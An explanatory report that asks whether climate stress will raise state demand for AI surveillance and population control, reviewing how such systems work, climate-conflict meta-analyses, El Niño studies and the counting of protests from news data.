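# Will climate stress raise state demand for AI-enabled population control?

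## The question and the steps it depends on

Climate change is raising temperatures and altering rainfall, and heatwaves, droughts and floods are becoming more common in much of the world. Many governments have also begun to monitor their populations with AI software that recognises faces in camera footage, links police records or reads online posts. Will climate stress increase demand for these systems? Governments facing climate-driven shortages might buy more of them than they otherwise would, or buy them sooner, and control their populations more tightly as a result.

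A drought could plausibly ruin a harvest, lead hungry people to protest, and prompt a frightened government to buy cameras. Researchers in separate fields have studied parts of this sequence, but nobody seems to have traced it from the weather to the contract. The answer therefore has to come from combining their findings, which may fail to connect at several points.

### What the words mean

Climate stress is lasting pressure on livelihoods, water, food or power supply from a changing climate. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, farmers and herders depend on the same water and grazing land, and unreliable rain sharpens the competition between them, according to Koubi's research review, *The Impact of Climate Change on Conflict* (2025). A climate shock is a single measurable departure from normal weather. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, similarly defines an extreme event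 as a value beyond a threshold near the upper or lower end of the observed range, according to the glossary of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre. In August 2022, for example, Pakistan's Sindh province received several times its usual August rain, and large parts of it flooded. Shocks are much easier to study because they have a date. Koubi notes that only a few studies deal with long-term shifts, so most of the evidence is about shocks, although people worry more about stress.

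Unrest means protests, riots, strikes and public threats or demands against the authorities, short of armed conflict. The antigovernment protests in Iran in January 2026 are an example. The pooled climate estimates, which combine many studies into one figure, measure group conflict, a broader category that runs from riots to civil war. The distinction matters because face recognition cameras are some help in controlling a march but very little in stopping a cattle raid.

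AI surveillance is a state's use of software to identify, track or flag people in its own population from cameras, phones, records or online text. In July 2026 Delhi police parked a van beside a demonstration by the Cockroach Janta Party, a youth protest movement. The van had cameras on a telescopic mast that could see in every direction. Joseph (2026), in *India*, reports that the student activist Aishe Ghosh asked the Delhi High Court to declare mass surveillance of protesters unconstitutional and to order the police to destroy the data.

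Finally, population control means state monitoring, restriction or deterrence of people's movement, speech and assembly, not control of birth rates. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, describes in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) a nationwide internet shutdown in Iran that was the longest in the history of its survey. Cutting off the internet takes no AI, and AI surveillance has to compete for government budgets with older tools of control such as curfews and soldiers.

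### What the systems do, and what they need

Face matching turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers and searches for the nearest string in a database of people whose names the police already have. It works on live or recorded video. It needs many named photographs, from identity cards, driving licences or arrests, and it needs decent images. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a survey of 176 countries for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that failure rates rise in poor weather or when the database pictures are fuzzy. An alert is of little use unless an officer is near enough to act on it.

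Linked police databases work mostly without facial recognition. In Xinjiang, in western China, police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to Feldstein, it combines camera footage, signals from devices that eavesdrop on wireless networks, number plates and identity cards scanned at checkpoints, and health, banking and legal records. When the platform flags someone, security forces detain that person for questioning. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six systems in six countries, found that simple rules determine who is detained, with no machine-learning prediction at that stage. The system also needs cooperation between agencies, which is scarce. They must hand over their records in a form that lets the software match entries about the same person. Many states fall short there, and Feldstein told Olvera (2024), in *How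 AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, that bureaucratic silos often keep security forces from sharing data.

Smart-city platforms, which vendors also call "safe cities", bring cameras, traffic sensors and emergency communications into one command centre. The Chinese company Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras in Nairobi, with a command centre supporting more than 9,000 police officers. Egypt's new capital has 6,000 face recognition cameras, and CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, reports a common view that the regime wants to prevent a repeat of the 2011 protests that toppled Hosni Mubarak. These platforms need network capacity, data storage, long-term funding for upkeep and steady electricity, which climate stress disrupts.

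Automated reading of posts and messages replaces a great deal of labour. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes how Chinese censorship long relied on tens of thousands of people searching for forbidden keywords. A language model can sort posts by meaning, which a keyword search cannot. *The party’s AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the Chinese Communist Party now uses such models to automate censorship and suppress dissent early. Officials in other countries can see roughly what to ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that asked ChatGPT to draft proposals for large social media monitoring systems. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports that one design would have crawled X, Facebook,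 Reddit and other sites for whatever political, ethnic or religious content the operator chose. The main requirement is access to the text. Public posts are easy to collect, while private messages require interception equipment, spyware or a seized phone. The model must also handle the local language.

### From a failed harvest to a camera contract

The main chain runs from shock to hardship, from hardship to unrest, from unrest to a purchase, and from the purchase to greater control.

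Whether a shock causes hardship depends on irrigation, grain reserves and how many people live off the land. Koubi describes three ways hardship can lead to unrest. People whose farms or jobs have stopped paying have less to lose by rebelling. Losses fall unevenly, which deepens grievances, especially along ethnic or class lines. A shrinking economy also cuts tax revenue, so the state is less able to help people or suppress dissent.

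The simple story gives too little weight to that loss of revenue, which makes unrest more likely but also leaves the treasury with less to spend on cameras. The same drought can therefore push a government towards buying them even as it makes them unaffordable.

Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT and co-author of a study of Chinese police purchases, told Olvera that AI surveillance systems give poor autocracies and weak democracies the deterrent power of a patrol without the cost of running one. That gives rulers a reason to buy them in response to unrest, though a ruler who faces hungry crowds may send grain or troops instead. Once bought, the systems can tighten control by helping police find and arrest organisers. They can also do so if people merely believe they work and stay at home, which is the "chilling effect" described in the *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*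 by Privacy International, a British campaign group. According to Olvera, Feldstein found that security agencies often exaggerate how powerful their systems are, and such a bluff can succeed for a while even when the software is very poor.

### Two routes that skip the unrest

A government can want to know where people are even if it does not fear them. After a flood, officials have to find stranded families, direct evacuations and hand out aid without paying the same household twice, and tracking technology helps with all of these tasks. Feldstein's closest working example is Saudi Arabia's management of the Hajj, where pilgrims wear wristbands that hold their identity, health needs and location, and cameras analyse the crowd in real time. The Saudi authorities built the system for crowd safety, with no recorded climate motive, but an evacuation would need much the same equipment. The COVID-19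 pandemic is a looser analogy. *Digital Directions* (2022), a newsletter of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), argued that emergency health measures had raised demand for surveillance tools and that the intrusion might outlast the emergency.

On this route, a system is first adopted for disaster management and later reused for control. A similar reuse happened in Moscow, where the city introduced its Sfera system as a modern way to pay on the metro. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 police had detained 141 residents whom Sfera identified, over their participation in protests. Some past protesters also described arrests ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place.

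In the displacement route, drought and flood drive some families to cities or across borders, and governments buy equipment to watch the arrivals or keep them out. On the border between the United States and Mexico, Feldstein describes towers from the Israeli firm Elbit that can spot a person 7.5 miles away, and others from the American firm Anduril whose software distinguishes humans from wildlife. Here too, the buyers' reasons had no demonstrable link to climate. Governments mostly use such systems to watch foreigners, at least at first, so how much the systems add to a state's control of its own population depends on whether officials use them domestically.

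### Demand, adoption and supply

Demand is what rulers want, adoption is what they buy and use, and supply is what sellers offer and at what price. Writers on surveillance often confuse the three, which can reverse a conclusion.

McConvey (2026) reports in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that in October 2026 Delhi Police had plans for riot vans with AI equipment and a network of face recognition cameras. Such a plan is good evidence of demand but weak evidence of adoption. A signed contract is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the technology works. For example, a Thai technology expert told Feldstein that Phuket's celebrated smart city turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

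States can buy the technology because suppliers promote or finance it, even when their own demand has hardly changed. Chinese sales pitches often come with loans on easier terms than the market's, and Feldstein names Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan as countries that might not otherwise have got the technology. In Mauritius, the Chinese government's financing required the buyer to hire Chinese firms. But suppliers do not always make the first approach. A Thai interior ministry official said that China had offered no AI, and that "Thais have to ask."

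Suppose a country hit by a cyclone takes a foreign reconstruction loan and spends part of it on a camera network. Climate has raised adoption there, but it may have done so by bringing in cheap money, without increasing the ruler's demand for surveillance. The title question is about demand, while most records show adoption, so a reader has to check which of the two each number measures.

### The comparison with baseline growth

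Governments were buying these systems before anyone linked them to climate stress. Feldstein counted 75 of 176 countries using AI for surveillance in 2019, and *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein 2022) counted 97 of 179. Some of that increase is because the later count added social media surveillance as a category. The index records only whether a country has any such system, so one pilot project counts as much as the surveillance in Xinjiang. IPVM, a research firm that covers the video surveillance industry, also objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* to Feldstein's comparison of use in China with use in Western democracies. Still, use is almost certainly growing, and falling costs, crime, terrorism and political ambition would keep increasing it even under a stable climate.

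A rise in surveillance in a country with worsening droughts doesn't by itself show that climate stress caused the rise. The useful comparison is with the baseline growth expected without additional climate stress. Climate scientists reason the same way about damage to crops or rivers, and under the IPCC wording reproduced in ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions*, the baseline without climate change can itself change over time.

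A hypothetical city has 1,000 smart cameras today. In ten years it would have 3,000 without more climate stress and 3,150 with it. Measured from today's level, the city would gain 2,150 cameras during a decade of bad droughts, but climate stress would account for only 150 of them, or 5 per cent of what the city would have had anyway. If a flood only leads a government to buy in 2029 what it would have bought in 2032, the difference disappears by 2032, though three extra years of monitoring may have deprived some people of their liberty. If a government would buy everything on offer regardless, climate stress can add almost nothing.

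### Standard deviations, fixed effects and instruments

The studies of climate, unrest and surveillance use a few simple statistical ideas. An example with two invented towns is enough to explain most of these ideas.

A standard deviation is the typical distance of a quantity from its own average. Suppose one town receives 400, 600, 400 and 600 millimetres of rain in four successive years. The average is 500 and every year is 100 away from it, so the standard deviation is 100. (When the distances differ, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance.) Another town also averages 500 but alternates between 300 and 700, so its standard deviation is 200. A year with 400 millimetres is therefore one standard deviation below average in the first town but only half of one in the second. Researchers can use this measure to compare a drought in Kenya with one in Spain,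 or a change in rainfall with a change in the number of protests.

When each step in a causal chain has a small effect, the overall effect is much smaller. If a drought of one standard deviation raises unrest by 0.1 standard deviations, and unrest of one standard deviation raises camera purchases by 0.1 standard deviations, then the drought raises purchases by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 standard deviations. This calculation also assumes that rulers respond to a bread riot after a failed harvest as they would to any other protest, which they may not.

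A fixed-effects comparison looks at how each place changes over time. Suppose a dry town has ten protests a year and a wet town has two. The gap may have nothing to do with dryness, because the dry town may also be larger, poorer or worse governed. Now suppose a drought hits only the dry town, and its protests rise from ten to twelve while the wet town's rise from two to three. The method assumes that something common to both towns, perhaps a national rise in fuel prices, added one protest in each, and it attributes the dry town's other additional protest to the drought. This removes the effect of every permanent difference between the towns, but not of a difference that appears at the same time as the drought. The method is also less useful for studying slow change, since people may adapt over thirty years to conditions that would ruin them in one.

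Cities with more protests may buy more cameras even if the protests aren't the cause, since a harsh governor might both provoke protests and like cameras. An instrument addresses this problem. It is something that changes the number of protests and has no other connection with cameras. Rain on the day of a planned march is a candidate because it keeps people indoors. Suppose that cities with dry weather on such days have, on average, half a protest more than cities where it rained, and later sign 1.5 more camera contracts. If the weather can affect contracts only through protests, each additional protest led to an average of 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3 contracts.

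This method requires that the weather affect surveillance purchases only through unrest. Koubi reports the standard objection to research that uses rainfall as an instrument for economic hardship, which is that rain may also affect conflict in other ways, such as through migration. The objection is stronger for surveillance. An afternoon shower on the day of a march is unlikely to affect camera purchases except through the march, but a great flood can lead a government to buy a tracking system for evacuations or border control even if nobody protests. Such a flood therefore cannot serve as an instrument for unrest.

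## Climate shocks and violent conflict: the pooled statistics

Researchers have done far more statistical work on whether bad weather leads to violence than on any later step that might lead a government to buy surveillance cameras. Since 2013 a group of economists in the United States has pooled this work three times. Their best-known estimate is that group conflict rises by 14 per cent in a hotter or drier spell, but their latest is about 2.5 per cent. If the latest estimate is right, climate stress causes much less violence than the early headlines suggested, and any effect of that violence on surveillance is also smaller.

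### One place in different years

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, kept only studies that made a fixed-effects comparison of a population with itself at different times, or whose data they could re-analyse that way. They ended up with 60 studies, which use versions of one equation:

conflict = β × climate + place + period + error

As with the two invented towns, the "place" term removes permanent differences between locations, and the "period" term removes whatever affects every location at once. β is then the change in conflict when the weather in a place departs from its own normal. The design works because neither governments nor rebel armies can cause a dry year.

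Hsiang and colleagues also excluded results that held income constant. If drought causes violence by making people poorer, comparing years with equal income removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Economists call this mistake a "bad control".

The studies report their results in different units, such as riots per degree or wars per millimetre of rain. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2014), in *Climate and Conflict*, a follow-up review that a journal published in 2015, set out the conversion to a common scale:

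standardised effect = (change in the chance of conflict per unit of climate) × (standard deviation of climate in that place) ÷ (average chance of conflict)

Suppose one extra degree raises a district's yearly chance of a riot by 2 percentage points, the standard deviation of its yearly temperature is half a degree, and its average chance of a riot is 10 per cent. The standardised effect is 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10, or 10 per cent. A year one standard deviation hotter than normal raises the chance of a riot from 10 to 11 per cent.

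A small increase in conflict risk can look alarming as a percentage when the baseline risk is low. Burke and colleagues give the example of Africa, where a country has a 25 per cent chance of having a civil conflict under way in a given year, but only a 1.2 per cent chance that a new one breaks out. An increase of one percentage point is a 4 per cent rise in the risk of ongoing conflict, or an 83 per cent rise in the risk of a new one. The earlier chain calculation uses standard deviations of unrest, so these percentages can't be multiplied directly into an estimate of camera purchases.

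Finally, the economists average the studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. Each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how uncertain its result is. A few very precise studies can therefore pull a pooled estimate a long way. Suppose one study finds 12 per cent with a standard error of 4, and another finds 2 per cent with a standard error of 1. The weights are 1/16 and 1, so the pooled figure is about 2.6 per cent, although the simple average is 7.

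### Why 14 became 2.5

The three well-known figures measure different things. The table gives estimates of how much group conflict increases with each standard deviation of worse climate.

| Year | What the number is | More group conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Median, any climate variable | 13.6% (reported as 14%) |
| 2013 | Weighted average, any climate variable | 11.1% |
| 2013 | Weighted average, temperature only | 13.2% |
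| 2014 | Weighted average, temperature in the same period | 11.3% |
| 2014 | Weighted average, rainfall over two periods | 3.5% |
| 2024 | Average, worse climate | about 2.5% |

The 14 per cent figure comes from 21 of the 60 studies, the ones on modern group conflict. The rest covered subjects such as assaults and the fall of ancient states. The figure is a median, and the average that Hsiang and colleagues calculated from the same studies is 11.1 per cent.

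In 2014 the economists separated temperature from rainfall. They also accounted for the previous period's weather, because heat might merely bring forward a riot that would have happened anyway. This year's count would then rise by one and next year's would fall by one, and a researcher who looked only at the hot year would mistake a change in timing for an increase in riots. The economists' figure of 11.3 per cent is for temperature in the same period, so it leaves out any later fall.

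The newest analysis is *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024). The figure of about 2.5 per cent comes from a summary, the International Growth Centre's *Does climate change cause conflict*, which describes it as the effect of a "moderate worsening" in climate, such as higher temperatures or less rain. If it covers every kind of climate variable, the comparable figure is the 2013 estimate of 11.1 per cent, and if it is mostly about temperature, the comparable figure is 11.3 or 13.2 per cent. Either way, the estimate has fallen by more than three quarters, and almost all of the drop came after 2014.

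*Climate change and conflict*, a column by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel for the economics sites VoxEU and VoxDev, describes the new estimates as "somewhat smaller" than the old ones. That is fair for violence between individuals, where the estimate fell from 2.4 to about 1.9 per cent, but it considerably understates the drop for group conflict.

The larger sample is probably part of the explanation. The literature roughly doubled in a decade, and the 2024 analysis covers 80 studies. The 2014 rainfall results were already a hint that more data might lower the estimate. The median study found an effect of 11 per cent over two periods, but the weighted average was 3.5 per cent, so the more precise studies must have tended to find smaller effects.

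The size of the areas and periods under study also matters, as Burke, Ferguson and colleagues discuss. A one-degree departure from the average temperature is ordinary for a week in an American county but enormous for a year across an African country. When researchers study small map squares and months instead of whole countries and years, a change of one standard deviation represents more ordinary weather, and it would be surprising if it had the same effect on a harvest.

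Another possibility is that striking early results were easier to publish than dull ones. Hsiang and colleagues argued against this in 2013. They had included unpublished working papers and re-analysed much of the raw data, and they found no strong sign of bias in a test of whether statistical strength grew with sample size as it should. Their case was reasonable at the time, but the later fall makes it less convincing.

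Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. The column by Burke and colleagues projects 4.9 to 9.8 per cent more group conflict by that year, which is this warming multiplied by the pooled estimate of 2.45 per cent per standard deviation. A region that would otherwise have 200 clashes a year would have about 210 to 220. The 2013 temperature estimate gives an increase of 26 to 53 per cent, so anyone who still uses it will overstate the effect about fivefold.

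### The dispute over what to pool

The 2013 analysis drew objections well before the estimate fell. In October 2014 the Norwegian political scientist Halvard Buhaug and 25 co-authors, including Nordkvelle and Koubi, challenged three of its assumptions in *One effect to rule them all*. Two months later, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel responded sharply in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*.

Buhaug and colleagues questioned whether the studies were independent of one another. Of 22 modern studies of group conflict, 19 included African countries, so many of them examined the same wars. Ignoring this overlap makes the average effect look more certain than it is. Hsiang and colleagues replied that they had tested for this. Even when they assumed a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of studies, higher than in the one example the critics gave, the average effect remained distinguishable from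 zero. That answers the objection as far as the existence of an effect goes.

The critics also objected to pooling very different events. A Hindu-Muslim riot after a failed monsoon and a civil war during a hot decade may have little in common, and an average over both may describe neither. Hsiang and colleagues replied that their method lets the true effect differ between studies, and that they had measured this variation. The spread between studies was about two thirds the size of the average effect. In their 2013 results, the middle 90 per cent of effects ran from −5 to 32 per cent, and the implied effect was below zero in about one setting in ten. The charge that they assumed a single effect is therefore wrong, but their results support much of the critics' objection, because an average of 11 per cent is a poor guide to any particular country if the true effect there could be −5 or 32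 per cent.

The third complaint, from Buhaug and colleagues, was that Hsiang and colleagues had left out studies that re-examined earlier findings, and that such studies are often sceptical. Hsiang and colleagues answered that they had dropped only exact replications. They then tested their result by adding hypothetical missing studies, each matching the most negative result in their sample. The average effect was 10.4 per cent with five of these studies and 8.2 per cent with twenty. It took more than 80 to make the effect indistinguishable from zero.

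This strongly supports the existence of an effect but only weakly supports its estimated size. Over the next decade, new studies lowered the average to about 2.5 per cent, well below the average calculated with twenty hypothetical studies that had unfavourable results.

Buhaug and colleagues also reran the analysis on their own selection of studies, limited to civil conflict and using the previous year's weather, and concluded that research so far had "produced mixed and inconclusive results". The reply lists several faults in this re-analysis. One was that the code searched for a variable name with the wrong capitalization, which silently dropped a study with a large temperature effect. Another was that the re-analysis treated the spread of the individual results as the uncertainty of their average. Among a hundred people whose ages run evenly from 1 to 100, the average is about 50, give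 or take six years, even though the ages themselves vary far more.

The correction is right, but a reader interested in one country, rather than the average across countries, needs to know the spread.

With these errors fixed, Hsiang and colleagues took the critics' own choice of studies, summed the effects from the year of the weather and the year after, and found that civil conflict rose by 4.1 per cent for each standard deviation. The rise was 11.2 per cent for temperature alone. They presented this as agreement with their original finding. Both results show an effect, but 4.1 per cent is little more than a third of the original 11.1 and much closer to the 2024 estimate. Evidence since then supports the economists' claim that worse climate raises conflict on average, but also the critics' distrust of the headline number.

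The two sides also meant different things by "important". In *Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change with machine learning*, a global simulation of the years 2000 to 2015, stable background conditions had the main influence on the risk of armed conflict, and departures from normal climate came next. Political scientists often take results like this as proof that climate is a minor matter. (Experts who took part in a Stanford University study put its influence at 3 to 20 per cent of the conflict risk over the past century.)

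Hsiang and colleagues gave a good answer in 2013, using crime as an analogy. Population explains most of the difference in crime between New York and North Dakota, but the number of police on the street can still change how much crime New York has on a given day. Similarly, background conditions mainly explain where wars happen, but weather may help explain when. That timing matters to a ruler deciding whether to buy surveillance equipment this year or in five years.

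Buhaug has since moderated his position. With Nina von Uexkull, another of the 26 critics, he wrote *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026) for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They accept that climate contributes to conflict where the damage exceeds what people can cope with. They also hold with high confidence that climate shocks alone have limited influence, and that poverty, bad government and past violence matter more.

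Two of their findings, both with medium confidence, bear directly on surveillance. Climate is more relevant to local, small-scale violence, such as fighting between communities, than to major wars. It also has a more consistent effect on the intensity of existing conflicts than on whether new ones start. Much of the violence that climate worsens therefore takes place far from the city squares where face recognition is useful, in areas where the state is often barely present.

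### Places already known for conflict

Critics also complain that researchers mostly study places already known for conflict. Those looking for a link between drought and war tend to go to Somalia or Sudan, which have plenty of both, and seldom study dry regions that stayed peaceful. Case studies chosen this way are almost bound to find some connection, but without peaceful dry regions for comparison, we can learn little from them about whether drought makes war more likely.

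The fixed-effects design protects against part of this problem. A study that compares hot and cool months within Somalia should find no effect if heat makes no difference there, even if Somalia is not typical. But the design cannot show whether the result holds elsewhere. Of the 22 modern studies, 19 include African countries, so the pooled estimate relies heavily on places with many farmers, weak governments and a history of fighting. Hsiang and colleagues note that poorer populations seem to react more strongly, and that civil war in rich countries does not depend much on climate.

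This matters for surveillance because its largest buyers may be quite different from the places studied. The countries with the most elaborate systems include China and the Gulf monarchies, which can import food and have strong police forces. An estimate from the Sahel is very little help in predicting whether a drought in Hebei, a province in northern China, will lead to violence. The International Growth Centre, a research body that advises governments of developing countries, goes further. It suggests that broad averages reveal little about where and why violence breaks out, and calls for closer studies of particular conflicts instead.

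### What El Niño adds

El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, affects weather around the world at once, drying out some regions and soaking others. Its cold counterpart, La Niña, tends to do the reverse. *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate* (Hsiang, Meng and Cane, 2011) used this cycle because a change across the whole tropics may affect societies differently from a local dry spell that spares neighbouring areas. The paper compared the same countries under El Niño and La Niña between 1950 and 2004. According to a summary by emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the chance of a new civil conflict in the tropics doubled in El Niño years, and the cycle may have played a role in 21 per cent of civil conflicts.

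The doubling and the 2.5 per cent are on different scales. The 2011 result compares opposite ends of the cycle rather than a change of one standard deviation, and it counts only new conflicts, which are rare, so a small absolute rise is a large percentage increase.

In 2026, Tyler Bagwell, a statistician at Rice University, and eight co-authors returned to the question with much finer data in *Global and Regional Climate Modes Modulate Armed Conflict Risk*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (abstract reprinted in WashU's *Diana O’Brien Co-Authors a New Article*). Student researchers used news reports and other primary sources in several languages to find where each conflict began. The data cover 555 conflicts between 1950 and 2023, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). The team could then compare local places that El Niño makes drier with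 others that it makes wetter, according to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*.

As in the older study, the risk of conflict was higher during El Niño than during La Niña, but the increase came mainly from places that El Niño makes dry. Where El Niño brings rain, the newer study found no credible relationship. This suggests that local drought raises the risk, since a general disturbance of the world economy, for instance through grain prices, would be less likely to produce a pattern that follows local drought so closely.

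The risk of conflict also did not rise steadily with the strength of El Niño's influence on local weather. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that violence became more likely only once a drought passed a certain threshold. But the evidence for a threshold changed with the size of the areas the researchers compared, so it would be unwise to infer a specific level of drought at which a country becomes dangerous.

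The Indian Ocean Dipole is a similar see-saw in the Indian Ocean's surface temperatures. Both of its extremes were associated with more conflict in the Horn of Africa and parts of Southeast Asia, which the team links to rapid swings in the weather.

*Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) finds that El Niño, which tends to reduce crop yields on African farmland, was followed by less political violence there in the weeks after the harvest. The suggested reason is that a poor harvest leaves armed groups with less to steal and less food for their own campaigns, while a good harvest under La Niña gives them more reason to attack. This contradicts Bagwell's team less than it seems to, because a drought might reduce raids on farmers in one season and still help to start a rebellion over a longer period. But it does mean that drought does not raise every form of violence at every time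 of year.

El Niño is also predictable months ahead. Bagwell's colleagues hope that governments and aid agencies will use the forecasts to send help before people have to leave their homes, but an interior ministry worried about unrest could use the same forecasts to anticipate it. Justin Mankin, a climate scientist at Dartmouth College and a co-author, warned that describing climate as a security problem "invites militarized responses" to what are really failures of development and government.

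The current El Niño will be a new test of the link between climate shocks and violent conflict. In September, PBS News' *Worsening El Nino threatens Asia with severe drought* (2026) reported that it was already depleting water supplies and reducing fish catches in Asia.

### Cash, work, water and a voice in government

If drought leads to violence by taking away people's income, a programme that replaces the income should weaken the link. Researchers have tested this by comparing how strongly weather affects violence before and after a programme starts, in places that receive it and places that do not. Burke and colleagues describe three such studies in their column.

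Thiemo Fetzer found that poor monsoon rains had less effect on India's Naxalite rebellion, a long-running Maoist insurgency, after the country began guaranteeing paid work to rural people. In Mexico, Garg and colleagues found that the cash transfer programme Progresa weakened the link between heat and murder, but that the link returned to its original strength within five years. Christian and colleagues found that a large cash transfer programme in Indonesia reduced the effect of rainfall on suicide.

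Burke and colleagues call this one of the most consistent findings in the field. It is encouraging, but only the Indian study covers group conflict. Murder and suicide are poor guides to armed group conflict and even poorer guides to protest. It is also unclear from the Mexican result whether the protection lasts.

Water and crops provide further support. Gatti and colleagues found that the connection between rainfall and violence in Indonesia was much weaker where farmers had irrigation and did not depend on this year's rain. In historical China, Jia found that the adoption of the sweet potato, which survives drought, weakened the link between droughts and peasant revolts between 1470 and 1900. The Chinese case is especially telling because a crop is unlikely to calm people in any way except by feeding them. (Cash transfers might also make a government more popular.)

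Political inclusion also seems to reduce the risk of conflict. Guariso and Rogall found that ethnic conflict in Africa became especially likely when a politically disadvantaged group received less rain than a more powerful neighbour. McGuirk and Nunn found that when drought pushed herders in the Sahel onto farmland before the harvest, the resulting fights were less common where herders had better representation in the national government.

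In a laboratory experiment, Almås and colleagues had people in Nairobi and in Berkeley, California, play games in hot and cooler rooms. In Nairobi, members of disadvantaged ethnic groups became more willing to destroy other players' winnings when it was hot. Destroying winnings in a game is much less serious than rioting, but the experiment rules out the objection that excluded groups just happen to live in drier places.

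On this evidence, climate-driven pressure for surveillance falls mostly on governments that neither share power nor pay farmers through a drought, because governments that do both face less violence to begin with. Outside help for those countries is also shrinking. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported in 2026 that the United States had made deep cuts to food aid and early-warning programmes that used to soften climate shocks, and that foreign aid from the G7 countries was set to drop by nearly 30 per cent. The pooled estimates come from decades when more of that help was available.

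### Yearly weather and decades of warming

All of these numbers come from weather that changed from one month, year or El Niño to the next. Climate change will unfold over decades, and using short-term changes to predict its effects is the weakest part of the 2050 projection.

Burke and colleagues explain in their 2014 review why the effects of slow climate change are hard to measure. Ideally, researchers would compare a society with itself at the same moment under different weather. Since that is impossible, they compare one year with the next and assume that little else has changed. This assumption is reasonable over a single year but not over forty, because a country in 2060 will have different people, cities, crops and rulers than it had in 2020. The slower the climate change, the less reliably a before-and-after comparison can isolate its effect.

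The yearly estimates are too high if people adapt to heat that comes every year, but too low if repeated shocks use up what protects them. A family may survive one drought by selling its cattle and have nothing left to sell in the next, and a village may pump groundwater through several dry years until the well fails. In 2013 Hsiang and colleagues argued that adaptation had not protected societies much, because researchers had linked climate departures lasting anywhere from an hour to a millennium to some form of conflict. But the evidence for the longest periods comes from ancient societies, which had no grain imports or weather forecasts.

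The projection also extends a straight line well beyond the range of experience. If a place's yearly temperatures follow a bell curve, a year more than two standard deviations above average comes about once in 44 years, and a year more than four above comes about once in 30,000. Under the 2013 expectation, departures of this size would be ordinary by 2050. Von Uexkull and Buhaug warn, with low confidence, that lessons from past research may lose their value in a much warmer world. The El Niño data provide weak evidence that violence increases suddenly once a drought passes some threshold. If it does, multiplying 2.45 per cent by four could be badly wrong for the hottest places but about right for the mild ones.

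## Climate shocks and protest

Researchers have tied police purchases of face recognition systems more to protests, demands and threats than to civil war. Whether bad weather leads to protests therefore matters more for surveillance than whether it starts wars. Fewer researchers have studied the effect of weather on protest than its effect on war, and nobody seems to have pooled their results into a figure comparable to the 2.5 per cent for group conflict.

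### Counting protests from the news

Researchers count protests from news reports because no official worldwide register exists. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) lists reported events with their date, place, participants and deaths. It counts a demonstration as a protest if the participants use no violence, even if others use violence against them, and as a riot if the participants turn violent. *Perceived Temperature, Trust and Civil Unrest in Africa* (Aboyadana and Alfano, 2021) reports 28,762 protests and 16,080 riots in the ACLED data for Africa from 2009 to 2018.

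The Global Database of Events, Language and Tone (GDELT) uses software to extract events from thousands of news sources. It probably misses fewer protests but often counts the same one many times. In *How Climate Change Affects Protest Behaviour*, a 2025 conference paper on the United States, Robertson, Harris and Singh found that GDELT listed 5,737 protests in one congressional district in a single month. They merged events of the same type on the same day in the same place, then dropped every event that only one article mentioned, which cut the total from 885,748 to 330,110.

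Dropping events with a single article is loosely based on capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one newspaper reports 60 protests and another reports 40, with 20 in both. The first newspaper reported half of the second's protests, so it probably reported about half of all protests, which puts the true total at about 120. This works only if the two newspapers choose their stories independently. If a censor keeps the same marches out of both, the method fails because the missing marches can't be inferred from the lists.

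Censorship can also change during a shock. Suppose a country has 100 protests a year and its press reports one in ten. A drought raises the true number to 120. If the press still reports one in ten, the count rises from 10 to 12, which is the correct percentage increase. If officials tighten censorship so that the press reports only one in fifteen, the count falls to 8, and the drought appears to have reduced protest. A fixed-effects comparison can't correct for this, because coverage changes at the same time as the drought. Counts can also overstate the effect of a disaster when reporters travel to the area and write about small protests they would normally ignore.

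These counts are therefore most reliable in countries with a free and busy press and least reliable in autocracies, which include some of the largest buyers of AI surveillance.

### Food prices

A climate shock can cause protests in a country with normal weather by raising the price of food. *Climate Change, Global Food Markets, and Urban Unrest* (Hendrix 2013) notes that only about 15 per cent of the world's food crosses a border, but local prices increasingly follow world prices. After heatwaves and wildfires hit Russia in 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev restricted exports of wheat, barley and rye. Koubi lists Mozambique and Egypt among the countries that had riots after weather disasters abroad pushed up food prices.

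The comparisons behind the pooled estimates mostly miss this route. A rise in the world price reaches every country at about the same time, so the "period" term removes it.

The agricultural economist Marc Bellemare (2015) instead studied the world as a whole, using monthly data from 1990 to 2011. Because unrest can raise food prices, for instance by closing roads and ports, he used natural disasters as an instrument for prices. He found that higher prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not. The instrument is the study's weak point, since a flood may also cause protests directly, for example if the government botches the rescue. According to Hendrix, Bellemare also found that the effect is strongest in low-income countries, where households spend a larger share of their budgets on food.

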